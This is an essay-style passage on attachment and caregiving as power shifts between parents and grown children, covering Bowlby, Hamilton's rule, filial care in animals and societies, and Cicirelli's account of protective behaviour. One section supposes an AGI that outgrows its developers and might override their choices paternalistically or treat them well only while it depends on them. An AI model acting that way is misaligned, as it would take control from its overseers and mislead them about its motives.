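# What happens to attachment when the dependent outgrows its caregivers in power

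## Attachment, caregiving and the reversal of power

In psychology, attachment is a lasting emotional tie to a particular person whom someone seeks out for safety and comfort. People first form such a tie in infancy, usually with a parent, when they can do almost nothing for themselves and the parent decides nearly everything. As children grow up and parents grow old, this inequality shrinks and often reverses, and many people end their lives in the care of children they raised. Psychologists, researchers on ageing and moral philosophers have asked what happens to the tie over that time. The same question now arises about artificial intelligence, because an AI system may come to surpass the developers who made it and at first controlled everything about it.

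### How attachment works

Most later work on attachment starts from *Attachment and loss*, by the British psychiatrist John Bowlby (1969). Evidence from animals persuaded Bowlby to reject the most widely held view at the time, that a baby comes to love its mother because she feeds it. The zoologist Konrad Lorenz had shown that newly hatched goslings follow whatever moving object they see, and after a time will follow nothing else, although they get no food from it. Harry Harlow, an American psychologist, gave infant rhesus monkeys two dummy mothers, and they preferred a soft one that supplied no food to a hard one that did. Bowlby, in *The Role of Attachment in Personality Development and Psychopathology*, counted Harlow's result as strong support for treating attachment as a motive in its own right, separate from hunger and sex. If it is, a child's attachment need not fade once the child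 can feed itself, as a tie based on feeding ought to.

Suppose a two-year-old is playing in a park, a little way from his mother, when a dog barks close by. He gets scared, cries and runs towards her. She hears him, hurries over and picks him up. Within a minute or so he calms down, wriggles out of her arms and goes back to his game.

Bowlby explained episodes like this one by a control system, similar to those that keep blood pressure and body temperature within limits. The attachment system regulates the child's distance from his mother and his access to her. It responds to signs of danger or stress, and to signs of where the mother is and whether she is available. Pain, cold, hunger, illness and fatigue all set it off, and so does a mother who is leaving or who pushes the child away, which is why a rebuff often makes a child cling harder. A slightly uneasy child may need only to glance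 at his mother or hear her voice, but a badly frightened one will not settle until she holds him. Even without any alarm, nearly all the young children J. W. Anderson watched out of doors stayed within about 200 feet of their mothers and turned back at that point. Bowlby thought the system's biological function was protection, above all from predators.

The mother in the park is the boy's attachment figure, the person he is attached to and sees as better able to cope than he is. She is a safe haven because he can run to her for comfort when something frightens him, and a secure base because her presence gives him the confidence to explore. (*Attachment Theory*, a teaching module from I-LABS at the University of Washington, defines both terms this way.) Over months of such episodes, the boy builds what Bowlby called an internal working model, a mental picture of himself and his mother together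 that he uses to predict how she will respond. By their fifth birthday, most children have a model that includes their mother's interests, moods and intentions.

Bowlby distinguished attachment, a lasting disposition to turn to one particular person that changes only slowly, from attachment behaviour, which comes and goes with circumstances. A woman of forty who telephones her father twice a month may therefore still be attached to him, and this would show in an illness or a disaster, when adults too want someone they know and trust. Bowlby held that for most people the bond to parents continues into adult life, and that in old age, when nobody older is left, people may direct their attachment towards the younger generation. He offered little evidence for these later stages. He relied on Young and Willmott's study of East London families, which concerned mothers and daughters, for adult ties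 to parents, and cited nothing for old age.

### Seeking care and giving it

The boy's mother in the park also became alarmed, acted on her alarm and calmed down when the episode was over. Bowlby described a mother's behaviour as a near mirror image of her child's. She goes to fetch her infant if he cries or strays too far, or if she takes fright, and this behaviour stops only when he is safe in her arms. The caregiving system is the set of motives that lead a person to protect and comfort someone in need.

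In the revised edition of his book, Bowlby distinguished sharply between attachment and caregiving. People direct attachment behaviour towards someone they see as better able to cope with the situation, and caregiving towards someone they see as less able. Parent and child are bonded to each other, but in this usage only the child is attached. These roles can change. Bowlby thought that husbands and wives often swap them and that this is healthy. A grown son or daughter may also become the caregiver when a parent is old.

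A child who has become stronger than his parent needs the caregiving system, which the infant's bond does not automatically supply. A boy who is deeply attached to his mother will go to her when he is afraid, but his attachment implies nothing about what he will do when she is afraid. If attachment were all he had, a mother who grew weak would simply be a protector who could no longer protect him. He might grieve, grow anxious or be angry with her, and then look for someone else to lean on, but none of that would get her to a doctor.

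Developmental evidence supports treating attachment and caregiving as separate systems. In *Neural basis of attachment-caregiving systems interaction*, Lenzi, Trentini and colleagues (2015) describe a caregiving system that in women stays immature until late adolescence, more than a decade after the attachment system is fully functional. Hormonal changes at puberty and a girl's own attachment history push it towards maturity, and it develops most during pregnancy and the months after birth. Brain-imaging research covered in their review shows that the areas active in caregiving partly overlap with those active in attachment, so the systems are related but distinct. It is unclear how far this applies to ageing parents, because the five studies of the systems' interaction that Lenzi and colleagues compare had between 16 and 42 participants each, all of them women, and used the faces and cries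 of infants as stimuli.

In *Filial Maturity and Caregiving to Aging Parents*, Morais, Faria and Fernandes (2024) surveyed 304 people in Portugal aged 35 to 64, each with a living parent of 65 or older. They propose that caregiving has its own working models, of oneself as able to help and of others as deserving help. They tested how well these models and attachment style predicted an understanding and mutually supportive relationship with the parent. Their full statistical model explained about a quarter of the variation, with the caregiving measures making the largest contribution, 16 percentage points. Attachment mattered mainly in combination with those measures. Among securely attached people, those who were better at recognising others' needs understood their parents better, while among insecurely attached people the same skill went with less understanding. Because the study relied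 on self-reports collected at one time, it cannot show that security came first and good care followed. But the pattern is consistent with the idea that attachment supports caregiving without replacing it. Mary Ainsworth, Bowlby's closest collaborator, wrote in *Attachments Beyond Infancy* that it was still unknown whether a parent and an adult child could each at times be the stronger one for the other.

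### What reverses, and in what order

Power reversal is the change by which the formerly dependent party becomes able to decide what happens to its former caregiver. In talk about families it tends to run together with two other changes, and the three are worth separating:

- The child stops needing the parent.
- The parent comes to need the child.
- The child becomes able to decide for the parent, for instance where she will live, who will treat her and what happens to her money.

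Any of these can happen without the rest. A retired judge with a broken hip may need her son to shop and drive for her but still make every decision herself. Bowlby described a case in which a mother who grew up anxiously attached turns her own small child into her attachment figure. The parent then needs the child, while the child still needs the parent for everything and decides nothing. Bowlby thought that such a reversal in childhood, unless very brief, was nearly always a sign of disturbance in the parent and a cause of it in the child, but he saw nothing wrong with a middle-aged daughter looking after her old father. The cases differ mostly in whether the caregiver has the means to give care.

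Children can usually support themselves decades before their parents need any help. The sociological study *Gender, parent-child relations and normative obligations* points out that, because people now live so long, parents and children can have a relationship as adults for longer than the child was dependent. *Inter-generational relationships at different ages*, an analysis of Dutch survey data from 4,589 respondents, found that the direction of the relationship had reversed only where the children were in the two oldest age groups. The relationship was also less central to people's lives in the older groups, though its quality was only slightly lower. The study compared people of different ages, so it does not show how any single family changed over time.

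When the reversal comes, the parent's decline causes it at least as much as the child's growth does. Karantzas and Simpson (2015) stress how hard it is for carers to come to terms with the failing health of someone who has often been a main source of comfort all along. By then the child has been an adult alongside another competent adult for perhaps thirty years, yet Morais and colleagues note that adult children are commonly unsure how to care for a parent without taking control of the relationship.

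### When the stronger party is an AGI

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means an AI able to do roughly the full range of human intellectual work, and possibly much more. If such a system outgrows its developers, the reversal need not resemble the one in families. The developers may be as healthy, clever and well organised as ever, and lose their lead only because the system has grown past them. The reversal also need not include thirty years of rough equality like those between parents and their adult children.

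The order of the changes could also differ. An AGI might become able to make many decisions for its developers while it still depended on people to make its chips and keep the electricity on. During that period it would have self-interested reasons to treat them well, so good treatment would be little evidence of a bond.

It is also unclear what would trigger an AGI's care. Humans usually respond to a sign of distress, such as a cry, a fall or a confused telephone call, and developers who have merely been outpaced show no such signs. Yet Bowlby's definition is comparative, and every human is less able to cope than a sufficiently capable AGI. An AGI that responded to distress would leave competent people alone until they were in trouble, while one that responded to the gap in ability might regard them as permanently in need of care. Bowlby's theory does not settle which it would be, because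 the two triggers can seldom be told apart in the human parents and children he wrote about.

All this assumes that the AGI has something like attachment or caregiving, and dependence alone does not create either. Bowlby insisted that a newborn's attachment grows out of what it is born with, including the ability to cry, suck and cling, and a bias towards human voices and faces. A machine could rely on its developers for all its electricity and code without being attached to any of them. Attachment in a machine is easiest to imagine in a brain-like AGI, a hypothetical AGI whose learning and motivation use algorithms similar to those of the human brain. Such a system would have innate drives of some kind, and its designers might try to model some of them on the drives behind human bonds. If they left those out, proposals to raise an AI as one raises a child would lack the innate drives that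 a child's upbringing depends on.

### Lapse, protection or paternalism

Three things can happen to a bond after the weaker party has become the stronger.

Attachment can lapse, so that the stronger party stops treating its old caregiver as anyone special, without necessarily becoming hostile. Bowlby mentions adolescents who cut themselves off from their parents, as one extreme of the ordinary range. He and his colleague James Robertson also saw something like a lapse in very young children who had spent time in hospital or a residential nursery without visits. On coming home, many of them treated their mothers almost as strangers and did not seek comfort even when badly hurt. The attachment usually came back after hours or days, often as intense clinging, so Bowlby concluded that the children had shut it off, not lost it. Nobody has yet had a chance to observe an AGI's bond under such strain,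 so it is an open question whether anything besides need holds that bond in place.

The bond can turn protective, with the stronger party using its power to keep the other safe while leaving that person's choices to them. Besides warmth, this requires the protector to understand that the other person has aims of their own and to work out what they are. Bowlby saw the beginnings of this in some children by the middle of their third year, when a child starts to infer what his mother is trying to do and to fit his own plans to hers. With an AGI, one would have to ask where its caring motive came from, and whether that motive attached to these particular people and to what they want for themselves.

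The bond can instead turn paternalistic, so that the stronger party still cares but overrides or bypasses the other's choices for their supposed good. Caregiving between parent and child is normally paternalistic, since a mother who fetches a toddler back from the edge of a pond does not ask his opinion. Bowlby remarks that many parents of two-year-olds hide their preparations for going out until the last minute to avoid a scene, and few people would object. Many would object strongly if a daughter, for much the same reason, hid from her father until the morning of the move that he was going into a care home, because he is a grown man with a view about where he lives. Whether an AGI treated its developers like the toddler or the father would depend on how it judged their competence, and on whether anyone could still overrule that judgement, as another of the father's children, a doctor or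 a court might overrule the daughter's.

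## Why evolution favours care for the young over care for the old

Nearly all mammals and birds look after their young, but grown offspring rarely look after an ageing parent. *Will AI treat us as its "parents"?*, from the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses this contrast to argue that AI, which lacks our evolutionary history, is unlikely to feel any duty towards its makers. Kinship alone cannot explain the contrast, because a mother and daughter are equally related to each other.

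### Hamilton's rule

In 1964 the British biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out when natural selection favours helping a relative at a cost to oneself. The condition, now called Hamilton's rule, is

r × B > C

Here r is the relatedness of the helper and the recipient, roughly the chance that a gene picked from one is also in the other because both inherited it from the same source. It is 0.5 between parent and child and between full siblings, and 0.25 between half-siblings. B is the number of extra offspring the recipient has because of the help, and C is the number the helper gives up. Health, comfort and extra years of life count only to the extent that they change these numbers. In 2010, Gorrell and colleagues tested the rule on wild red squirrels in Yukon, Canada, whose females sometimes adopt orphaned pups. The females adopted orphans when r × B was greater than C, and never when it was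 less.

Suppose a woman regularly gives food to her mother, who is past childbearing, and that going short reduces the number of children the daughter can expect to have by 0.05. The mother will have no more children however well she eats, so B is zero and selection works against the habit. Now suppose the daughter gives the same food to her own small son, who has his whole reproductive life ahead of him, and that it raises the number of children he can expect to have by 0.2. Relatedness is 0.5 in both cases, but r × B is now 0.1, twice the daughter's loss, so selection favours feeding him.

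The result changes if eating well lets the old woman mind her daughter's children, and an average of 0.1 more of them survive. The daughter loses 0.05 offspring by feeding her mother but gains 0.1, so feeding her mother increases the daughter's reproductive success.

If the grandmother instead lives with the daughter's full brother, and 0.1 more of his children survive, the daughter gains 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. This equals what she loses by giving the food, so selection does not favour giving it. (Counting the nieces and nephews directly, at a relatedness of 0.25, gives a gain of 0.025, but the daughter's own lost offspring must then count at 0.5, which gives a loss of 0.025.) With a half-brother the gain is 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025, half her loss. In this narrow sense, a grown child gains more from feeding a parent who works in the child's own household than one who works in a sibling's, and does best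 when the parent works in the child's household but a sibling provides the food.

### Grandmothers and other helpers

By the same reasoning, it is odd that women outlive their fertility by decades. Most women have their last child by 38, yet among the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, women who reach 50 regularly live into their seventies. *Lack of intergenerational reproductive conflict, rather than lack of inclusive fitness benefits* (2023), a study of pilot whales, lists only four other mammals in which a substantial life after reproduction is well established: killer whales, short-finned pilot whales, belugas and narwhals.

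According to the grandmother hypothesis, selection lengthened women's lives because older women who helped to feed their grandchildren left more descendants. *Life history impacts on infancy and the evolution of human social cognition* (2023) sets out one version. As the seasons in ancient Africa grew harsher, plants that store water and starch underground spread. Adults could dig up plenty to eat, but small children were not strong enough, so weaned children still needed adults to feed them. In a small sample of Hadza families, mothers usually managed this themselves, but when a mother had a newborn, the grandmother supported the weaned children. A woman with that support could have her next baby sooner, and a grandmother who aged a little more slowly could give more of it. Over many generations, selection would then favour both shorter gaps between births and longer lives.

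Researchers still dispute the grandmother hypothesis. *Demography of grandmothering* (2025), on the Agta foragers of the Philippines, notes that studies do not consistently link grandmothers to better outcomes for mothers and children. *Menopause Averted a Midlife Energetic Crisis With Help From Older Dependent Children* (2026) lists rival explanations, including that selection for long-lived men lengthened women's lives as a by-product. Even if the hypothesis is right, it explains why grandmothers give help, as when a Hadza woman digs tubers for her grandchildren, but not why their children would feed them once they need help themselves.

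Garay, Számadó and colleagues (2018), in *Caring for parents*, took up the missing step. They modelled families of children, fertile parents and grandparents, and asked whether a habit of giving resources to one's post-fertile parents could spread even though it reduces the giver's own survival or fertility. In one version of the model, the habit spreads when

a × p × (b − g) > s

where a is how much a grandparent's help does for children's survival, p is the survival rate of parents, b measures how well support keeps grandparents alive, g is the grandparents' survival rate without support, and s is the average survival rate of children. The bracket matters most here. If b is 0.75 and g is 0.25, the bracket is 0.5. If grandparents would have survived at a rate of 0.7 anyway, it shrinks to 0.05, and their help to the children would have to be ten times as effective to make up for it. Where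 grandparents do nothing for their grandchildren, the habit never pays. It also cannot begin until some mothers live past their fertile years, and Garay and colleagues therefore find its rarity unsurprising.

If daughters help their parents because the parents help with childcare in return, which allows the daughters to have more children, then women who can still conceive should help their parents more than women who cannot. Arnot and Mace (2021) tested this prediction in *An evolutionary perspective on kin care directed up the generations*, on 934 British women aged 55 or 56, each with a living parent and at least one grandchild. After adjusting for employment, health, the parents' ages and other circumstances, they estimated that women who no longer menstruated spent about 35 per cent less time helping their parents than women who still did, and about 55 per cent more time looking after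 grandchildren.

The second result is fairly solid, but the first is not. Only 98 of the women were still menstruating, and few if any of them would have had another baby at that age. Adding menstrual status barely improved the statistical model of help to parents. Before adjustment, the difference was in the opposite direction, with a median of two hours a week among women who had stopped menstruating and one hour among those who had not.

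Humans are what biologists call cooperative breeders, meaning that individuals other than the parents regularly help to raise the young. According to *Alloparental Support and Infant Psychomotor Developmental Delay* (2024), mothers in hunter-gatherer and small farming societies give around half of a small child's direct care and fathers relatively little, while grandmothers and older siblings are often the most important of the other carers.

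*Will AI treat us as its "parents"?* links human filial care to this way of life, in which grown offspring stay with the family and help to bring up their siblings. Hamilton's rule shows how evolution can favour staying. A full brother or sister carries, on average, as many of one's genes as one's own child does, so a daughter who gives up one baby so that her parents can raise two more passes on more of her genes. This benefit ends when her mother stops having babies. Any help after that needs another explanation, either some other return, such as childcare, or a habit that outlasts its original use.

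### Ageing parents in other species

Primates share food mostly with their young. According to *Information transfer through food from parents to offspring in wild Javan gibbons* (2020), researchers have reported parents passing food to offspring in most primate species, while sharing between unrelated adults is rather uncommon. *Who Was Helping?* (2013) describes a comparison across primates which found that sharing among adults evolved in exchange for mating or support in conflicts, and only in groups whose members also share food with infants. An old mother has little to offer in return for food.

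The best-documented case of care for an old parent comes from the giant otter, a cooperative breeder. *Aid to a Declining Matriarch in the Giant Otter (Pteronura brasiliensis)* (Davenport, 2010) describes one family on a lake in Peru over four seasons. From 2004 to 2006 its breeding female, Cacao, led the group, caught and shared more large fish than any other member, and never begged. In 2007 she was at least 13, had no cubs, and seemed to be losing her eyesight and mobility. Davenport did not see her catch any large fish. Three times she lost the group during a chase and screamed, and the others swam over and led her back. In 41 hours of observation she begged 43 times and got a share 11 times.

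That is a success rate of 26 per cent, against 63 to 70 per cent for young otters in earlier years. Cacao's three offspring helped her, but not generously. They shared with her in 6 of 34 attempts, and one son refused all seven times. The most generous otter was her new mate, who was not related to the offspring and had a reason to keep a breeding partner alive. He shared in 4 of 7. (Davenport could not identify the donor in the other two attempts.) By July 2008 Cacao had gone and her eldest daughter had taken over as breeding female, so Cacao never became a helping grandmother. Davenport leaves several explanations open, including strong attachment, a benefit to the family from an old female's knowledge, and helping behaviour meant for cubs but directed at her in a year without any.

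There is little evidence outside this family. Davenport cites scattered reports of elephants, African wild dogs, mountain gorillas and bonobos briefly helping sick or injured relatives, and of adult chimpanzees of both sexes helping their mothers when they no longer needed maternal protection themselves.

Even in killer whale populations where sons and daughters stay with their mother for life, researchers have mostly documented help from the old mother to her grown offspring. Emma Foster and colleagues found in 2012 that adult males were far more likely to die in the year after their mother's death, which suggests that she had been supporting them. *Menopause in nonhuman mammals* (2025) cites toothed whales as support for the grandmother hypothesis, which also concerns help that old females give.

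Care for the old may seem rare partly because it is hard to observe. Wild animals seldom survive long once they are feeble, and few field workers know the same individuals well enough, for long enough, to notice a grown daughter feeding her parent. It is much easier to see birds and mammals feeding their young.

### How human societies have treated the old

In small-scale human societies, too, food moves mainly from older people to younger ones. In the 1990s the anthropologist Hillard Kaplan compared what people of different ages produced and ate among the Ache of Paraguay and the Piro and Machiguenga of Peru, who live by foraging and farming. Children ate more than they produced well into their teens, while older adults, including grandparents, went on producing more than they ate. Such societies may still care for the frail, because people who can no longer work are too few to change the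 average much.

People who did become helpless were treated very differently. In *Aging in Primitive Societies*, the American sociologist Leo Simmons (1962) drew on a survey of 71 peoples around the world. Among nearly a third of them, old people were reported to be customarily killed by violence. Abandonment was also fairly common, especially among groups who had to keep moving to find food. Simmons thought it had often begun as a necessity and then continued after the conditions that caused it had ended.

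The anthropologist Anthony Glascock made a later count, in work that began with Susan Feinman in the early 1980s. Jay Sokolovsky's *Status of Older People* reports that about a fifth of the societies in Glascock's global sample killed some of their old people, and 84 per cent showed some form of non-supportive treatment. The second figure includes any society with some such treatment, however well most of its old people lived. Glascock commonly found support and death-hastening in the same society, and which of them an old person received usually depended on their condition. People who could still function kept their place, while communities mostly killed or neglected those they saw as decrepit, who could barely carry out basic tasks.

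This is close to what Garay and colleagues' model would predict, since supporting a grandparent who can no longer help the children brings no evolutionary benefit. But it is not strong evidence for the model, because a family with too little food might make the same distinction without any thought of descendants.

Killing an old person is not always a sign that the bond has lapsed. Simmons repeats a 1916 account of the Inuit of Labrador, who treated old people with great respect and put some to death when life became a burden, usually at their own wish, and saw this as proof of devotion. In some societies the old person chose which child should do it. Simmons found reports of honour attached to such a death in only about half of the groups that practised it, so the Labrador case cannot be taken as typical.

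Both counts depend on what travellers and ethnographers wrote down. Sokolovsky considers Simmons's earlier book, on which the 1962 article draws, to be of lasting value but seriously flawed in method. In a 2001 review of the sources on native North America, Anja Schulte criticised their reliance on hearsay and uncredited copying, but accepted that some positive evidence remained. The story that old people in Sweden leapt to their deaths from a cliff is probably a legend. The exact shares are therefore uncertain, but a great many reports would have to be false for the practice never to have existed.

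### Is filial care an instinct?

People commonly attribute a parent's protection of a child to instinct, but Simmons saw “no evidence at all” in this record that the security old people get from their descendants has a similar biological basis. He thought humans learn to care for the old and can unlearn it.

Hamilton published the rule two years after he wrote, and it gives his conclusion a better foundation than he had. Helping a child leads to more descendants under a wide range of conditions, while helping an old parent does so only under narrow ones. Selection also had few cases of dependent old age to act on. Sokolovsky puts people over 65 at about 3 per cent of a tribal village, and Simmons observed that before modern times hardly anyone lived long in a helpless old age. Lenzi and colleagues described in their review how hormonal changes in pregnancy and after birth prepare a mother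 to give care, but nobody has found a comparable change in a son whose father comes to need care.

The killing of the old, though, is weaker evidence than it seems against an instinct to care for parents. Many societies have also practised infanticide, and few people conclude from this that parental love is merely taught. A strong motive can give way under hunger or custom. If variation between cultures counts against an instinct to care for parents, it ought to count against the instinct to care for children as well.

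Garay and colleagues suggest that selection may have left people with an innate tendency to honour their parents that persists today even where grandparents no longer improve their grandchildren's survival. Their model shows that such a tendency could have spread, but the result is the same whether parents pass it on through genes or through teaching, so the model is not evidence that the tendency is innate rather than taught.

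An intermediate position is that evolution may have equipped people with fairly general motives, such as responding to helplessness or favouring close kin, which extend to parents although selection shaped them mainly for other uses. Madsen and colleagues (2007) asked people in Britain and Zulu people in South Africa to hold a painful posture, and the longer they held it, the more money or food a named relative received. They held it longer for closer relatives, and the closest group included parents as well as siblings. A motive based on kinship need not depend on whether the relative can still have children. On this view, filial care has biological roots but is not as strong an instinct as parental care, and it would depend more on upbringing, circumstances and the particular relationship. That seems the most likely reading of the evidence, though nobody has tested it directly against the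 alternatives.

Defenders of a stronger view can reply that human care for the old is ancient and widespread. Arnot and Mace note that norms promoting it exist in many cultures, including hunter-gatherer ones, and a few fossils suggest that help for the infirm goes back much further. A skull from Dmanisi in Georgia, about 1.8 million years old, belonged to an early human who had lost nearly all their teeth years before dying. A Neanderthal from Shanidar Cave in Iraq lived for years with a withered arm and probably one blind eye.

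Such remains show that someone survived a disability, but researchers infer the care. The anthropologist Katherine Dettwyler argued in 1991 that people with serious impairments may have managed more for themselves than excavators assume. A toothless person, for example, can pound food or choose soft food. Where there was help, bones cannot show whether it came from a daughter, a mate or the whole band. Observations of living foragers are more informative on this point. Among the !Kung of southern Africa, old people who had lost their spouse and had no children or other close relatives to care for them were unlikely to live to a very old age, according to a study cited by Garay and colleagues.

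## How a grown child's attachment turns into protection of a parent

If people inherit only a general readiness to help close relatives, whether a particular son or daughter looks after a particular parent must depend a good deal on the tie between them. Attachment is an obvious candidate for that tie, but it makes people seek out someone stronger, and a fifty-year-old seldom turns to his mother when he is frightened. The American psychologist Victor Cicirelli proposed that attachment still motivates this care, because a grown child looks after an ailing parent to avoid losing a person who has always meant safety.

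### What moves to friends and partners

An attachment figure provides company, a safe haven and a secure base, and other people can take over these functions one at a time.

In the 1990s the American psychologists Cindy Hazan and Debra Zeifman asked children and adolescents aged 6 to 17 whom they turned to for each function of attachment. Nearly all preferred their friends' company to their parents'. Between about 8 and 14 they also came to prefer friends for comfort. The secure base was the last function to shift from parents to peers. Among those aged 15 to 17, 41 per cent had transferred every function to someone of their own age, usually a boyfriend or girlfriend, and most of the others still relied on a parent as their secure base. Adults had generally transferred every function only if they had been with a partner for about two years or longer.

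Other researchers ask people to place those they know in three circles around themselves, according to closeness. Karantzas and Simpson (2015), in *Attachment and Aged Care*, report that adult children in these studies tend to describe strong ties to both mothers and fathers, while older people's strongest ties are to their spouses and adult children. But people can feel close to someone without ever going to them for comfort, and Karantzas and Simpson add that nobody has shown that a person in the innermost circle is an attachment figure.

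Meanwhile, parents tend to have fewer people to rely on as they age. In *Attachment relationships in old age*, Cicirelli (2010) asked 80 married and widowed people aged 60 to 99 whom they sought out, whom they relied on for comfort and who gave them confidence. They named fewer people than younger adults had in earlier research, and the widowed named fewer than the married. So by the time a mother needs help, she may have few people to lean on besides her daughter, who may have a husband and several friends.

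Some mothers turn to their daughters much as small children turn to their mothers. Steele, Phibbs and Woods observed women with dementia reuniting with their daughters after a separation. Some of the women sought closeness, kept up contact and responded warmly. Their daughters tended to talk more coherently about their own childhood attachments, and this link held after the researchers accounted for the severity of the dementia.

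### What remains of the bond to a parent

In *Attachments Beyond Infancy* (1989), Ainsworth treated attachment as one kind of affectional bond, a lasting tie to a particular person whom nobody else can replace. Someone with such a bond wants to stay close to the other person, is distressed by unexplained separation, is glad at a reunion and grieves at a loss. In an attachment, the person also looks to the other for security and comfort. Ainsworth thought that most adults keep a meaningful tie to their parents even after a partner has become their main source of comfort and the parents matter to fewer parts of their lives. She cited grief as evidence, since people usually mourn a parent even if they stopped needing that parent for anything practical decades earlier.

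Grief is good evidence that the bond has lasted, but weaker evidence that the bond is still attachment in the strict sense, since parents also mourn children they never relied on. To show that a forty-year-old is still attached to her father, one would need signs that she still gets some sense of safety from him.

Karantzas and Simpson think that adults still get a sense of security from their parents, mostly by thinking about them. A toddler needs his mother to hold him or at least to be in sight, whereas a woman facing a hard decision may feel steadier after imagining what her father would say. Occasional visits and phone calls renew the feeling. This would explain why Troll and Smith found in 1976 that the strength of young adults' ties to parents and grandparents did not depend on how often they met or how near they lived.

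A grown child can carry her father in her mind as a source of safety only while she can count on him to be there. This would explain why his illness can upset her even if she has not asked him for help in years.

### Cicirelli's account of protection

Suppose this woman, now forty-eight, learns that her father has had a small stroke. She stopped relying on him day to day long ago, but he is still one of the people who make her feel that the world is in order, and she realizes that she may lose him. A toddler who felt a similar alarm when his mother walked out of the door would follow her. Following her father would not help this woman, because he isn't leaving and the danger is to his health. She would feel safer if he stayed alive and well, so she drives him to the hospital, sorts his tablets into a box marked with the days of the week and has a rail put up beside the bath.

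Cicirelli called a grown child's efforts to protect a parent "protective behaviour". It aims to preserve or restore the threatened attachment figure and to delay the loss for as long as possible. On his account, the same motive that once made a daughter seek her father's protection leads her to protect him when he grows weak. She cares for him partly for her own sake, and her care goes to him in particular because no other old man could replace him.

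In 1983 Cicirelli used a path model to relate a child's feelings of attachment to contact with the parent, the help the child was giving and the help the child intended to give later. In a path model, the researcher decides beforehand which variables may influence which others, then estimates the strength of each link. Children with a stronger attachment were more willing to give care in the future. In that study and another in 1993, daughters who were more attached to their mothers also gave more help and felt less burdened by it.

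These results fit Cicirelli's account but do not test its central claim, that fear of loss moves the child to act. Karantzas and Simpson wrote in 2015 that nobody had yet tested that claim. They also question how to interpret measures of this kind. In a questionnaire that Cicirelli published in 1995, daughters rate statements such as "The thought of losing my mother is deeply disturbing to me", and a high score counts as a strong and secure attachment. But people who are securely attached to a dying parent usually begin to adjust to the loss before it comes. Karantzas and Simpson therefore think that a moderate score may indicate security and a very high one anxious clinging.

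The influence may also run the other way, with children growing more attached to a parent because they are looking after them. Pruchno, Peters and colleagues, in *Attachment among adult children and their institutionalized parents*, analysed data from 424 people with a parent in long-term care. In their model, the amount of help a child gave predicted the child's guilt, and guilt, together with the parent's mood, predicted how attached the child felt. Like Cicirelli, they chose the direction of the links in advance, so their model does not refute his.

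### The rival explanation

The daughter may instead see that her father is in trouble and want to help. In that case his stroke activates her caregiving system, and the prospect of losing him doesn't explain her response. Karantzas and Simpson regard the two explanations as equally plausible.

The caregiving system and Cicirelli's mechanism both predict that a daughter will drive her father to the hospital, so her doing it doesn't show which explanation is right. Their predictions differ when he is distressed but not in danger. If he is miserable because arthritis has stopped him playing the piano, the caregiving system should still respond, but Cicirelli's mechanism gives her little reason to help because she is not about to lose him. The opposite case, in which he feels well but has dangerously high blood pressure, is a weaker test because caregivers respond to danger as well as distress.

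Comparing children would also help test these explanations. If protection comes from the fear of losing a source of security, a son who gets nearly all his security from his wife should do less for his mother than an equally fond son who lives alone. The caregiving explanation, if anything, predicts the opposite, because the happily married son has fewer worries of his own and so more attention to spare. Researchers could also make some carers feel more secure temporarily, as psychologists already do in experiments by having people think about someone who loves them. A reassured daughter should feel less urgency if fear of loss is driving her, and should help more readily if her own fears have been getting in the way.

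In most experiments and observations with strangers and romantic partners, securely attached people tend to put their own need for comfort aside and attend to the other person. These studies concern passing stresses, and Karantzas and Simpson ask whether the same holds over years of caring for a parent who will not recover. The child's attachment system might become so active that it crowds out caregiving, or both might operate at once. They expect the outcome to depend on the child's attachment style, which psychologists describe by levels of anxiety (worry about being rejected or left) and avoidance (discomfort with closeness and with depending on others). People who are low on both count as secure. Karantzas and Simpson suggest that a secure child feels alarmed first and then turns to what the parent needs. An anxious child swings between helping too much and asking the frail parent for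 reassurance, they suggest, while an avoidant child tries to damp down both attachment and caregiving.

In the studies that Karantzas and Simpson review, anxiously attached adult children gave their parents less emotional and practical support than others did. This counts against the simplest version of Cicirelli's account, in which children help mainly because they fear losing the parent. If that were so, the children who most fear losing people should help the most. Cicirelli could reply that fear prompts help up to a point and makes people less able to give it beyond that, but then something else must also determine whether a frightened child attends to the parent's needs or her own.

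Goldberg (2022), in *Filial Maturity, Resolution of a Parent's Disease, and Well-Being in Offspring*, surveyed 140 Israelis, most of them women, who had a parent with Alzheimer's disease. Children who felt more love for the parent and gave more help had accepted the diagnosis less, although Goldberg had expected those with the best relationships to accept it more easily. Greater acceptance was associated with greater well-being. Goldberg explains that these children start to lose the parent long before the death and have to reconcile the parent they knew with the one they now visit. Because Goldberg surveyed people only once, it is also possible that those who were struggling described the relationship as warmer than it was.

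### The filial crisis

Cicirelli's daughter tries to hold on to what her father has been to her. An older account starts from the same moment but recommends nearly the opposite. In 1965 the American social work researcher Margaret Blenkner argued that most people go through a filial crisis in their forties or fifties, when they realise that they can no longer rely on a parent in times of trouble and that the parent may now need to rely on them. A child who comes through the crisis reaches filial maturity. He gives up the adolescent's wish to rebel and break away, sees his mother as a person with her own needs, limits and history, and becomes someone she can depend on. Blenkner distinguished this from treating the parent as a child. The mature son fits his help to his mother's needs and respects her individuality.

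The sociologist Corinne Nydegger later described filial maturity as two processes that begin long before any crisis. Distancing starts in adolescence, as the child builds a separate life and comes to see the parent objectively, faults included. Comprehending comes later, as the child comes to understand the parent's world and what shaped the parent's choices. Having a job, a marriage or children may help. A man who resented his father's long hours may see them differently once he has a mortgage.

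According to *Reliability and Validity of the Dutch Translation of the Filial Maturity Measure* (Van Bruggen, Bode and colleagues, 2015), a parent's need for care shows whether a grown child has learned to understand the parent and keep enough distance. A child who has never learned to understand the parent may not notice that the parent needs support. One who has never gained enough distance may feel that no amount of care is sufficient and become guilty, exhausted or depressed. This child may also panic when the parent can no longer fill their old role, which can make it harder for the parent to accept help. Too much distance is also a problem, since quarrels and resentment can prevent the child from ever understanding the parent's circumstances.

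Filial maturity gives a reason to think that protecting a parent involves more than attachment left over from childhood. To see what the parent needs, the child has to stop needing the parent as a protector, at least in part. Cicirelli's mechanism, fear of losing the parent, works only while the child still needs the parent. The two could be stages of one process, with fear of loss drawing the child's attention and maturity shaping the response, but nobody has followed families through the transition to check.

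Researchers usually measure Nydegger's two processes with a short questionnaire of about ten statements. The comprehending half works reasonably well. The distancing half includes statements such as "My parent has some really annoying habits", which a calm, independent adult and a bitter one might both agree with. In the Portuguese and Croatian versions, the distancing items are also not very consistent with each other, with a reliability coefficient of about 0.57, when researchers usually look for at least 0.7. A high distancing score may therefore reflect irritation at least as often as healthy independence.

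### What Morais and colleagues found

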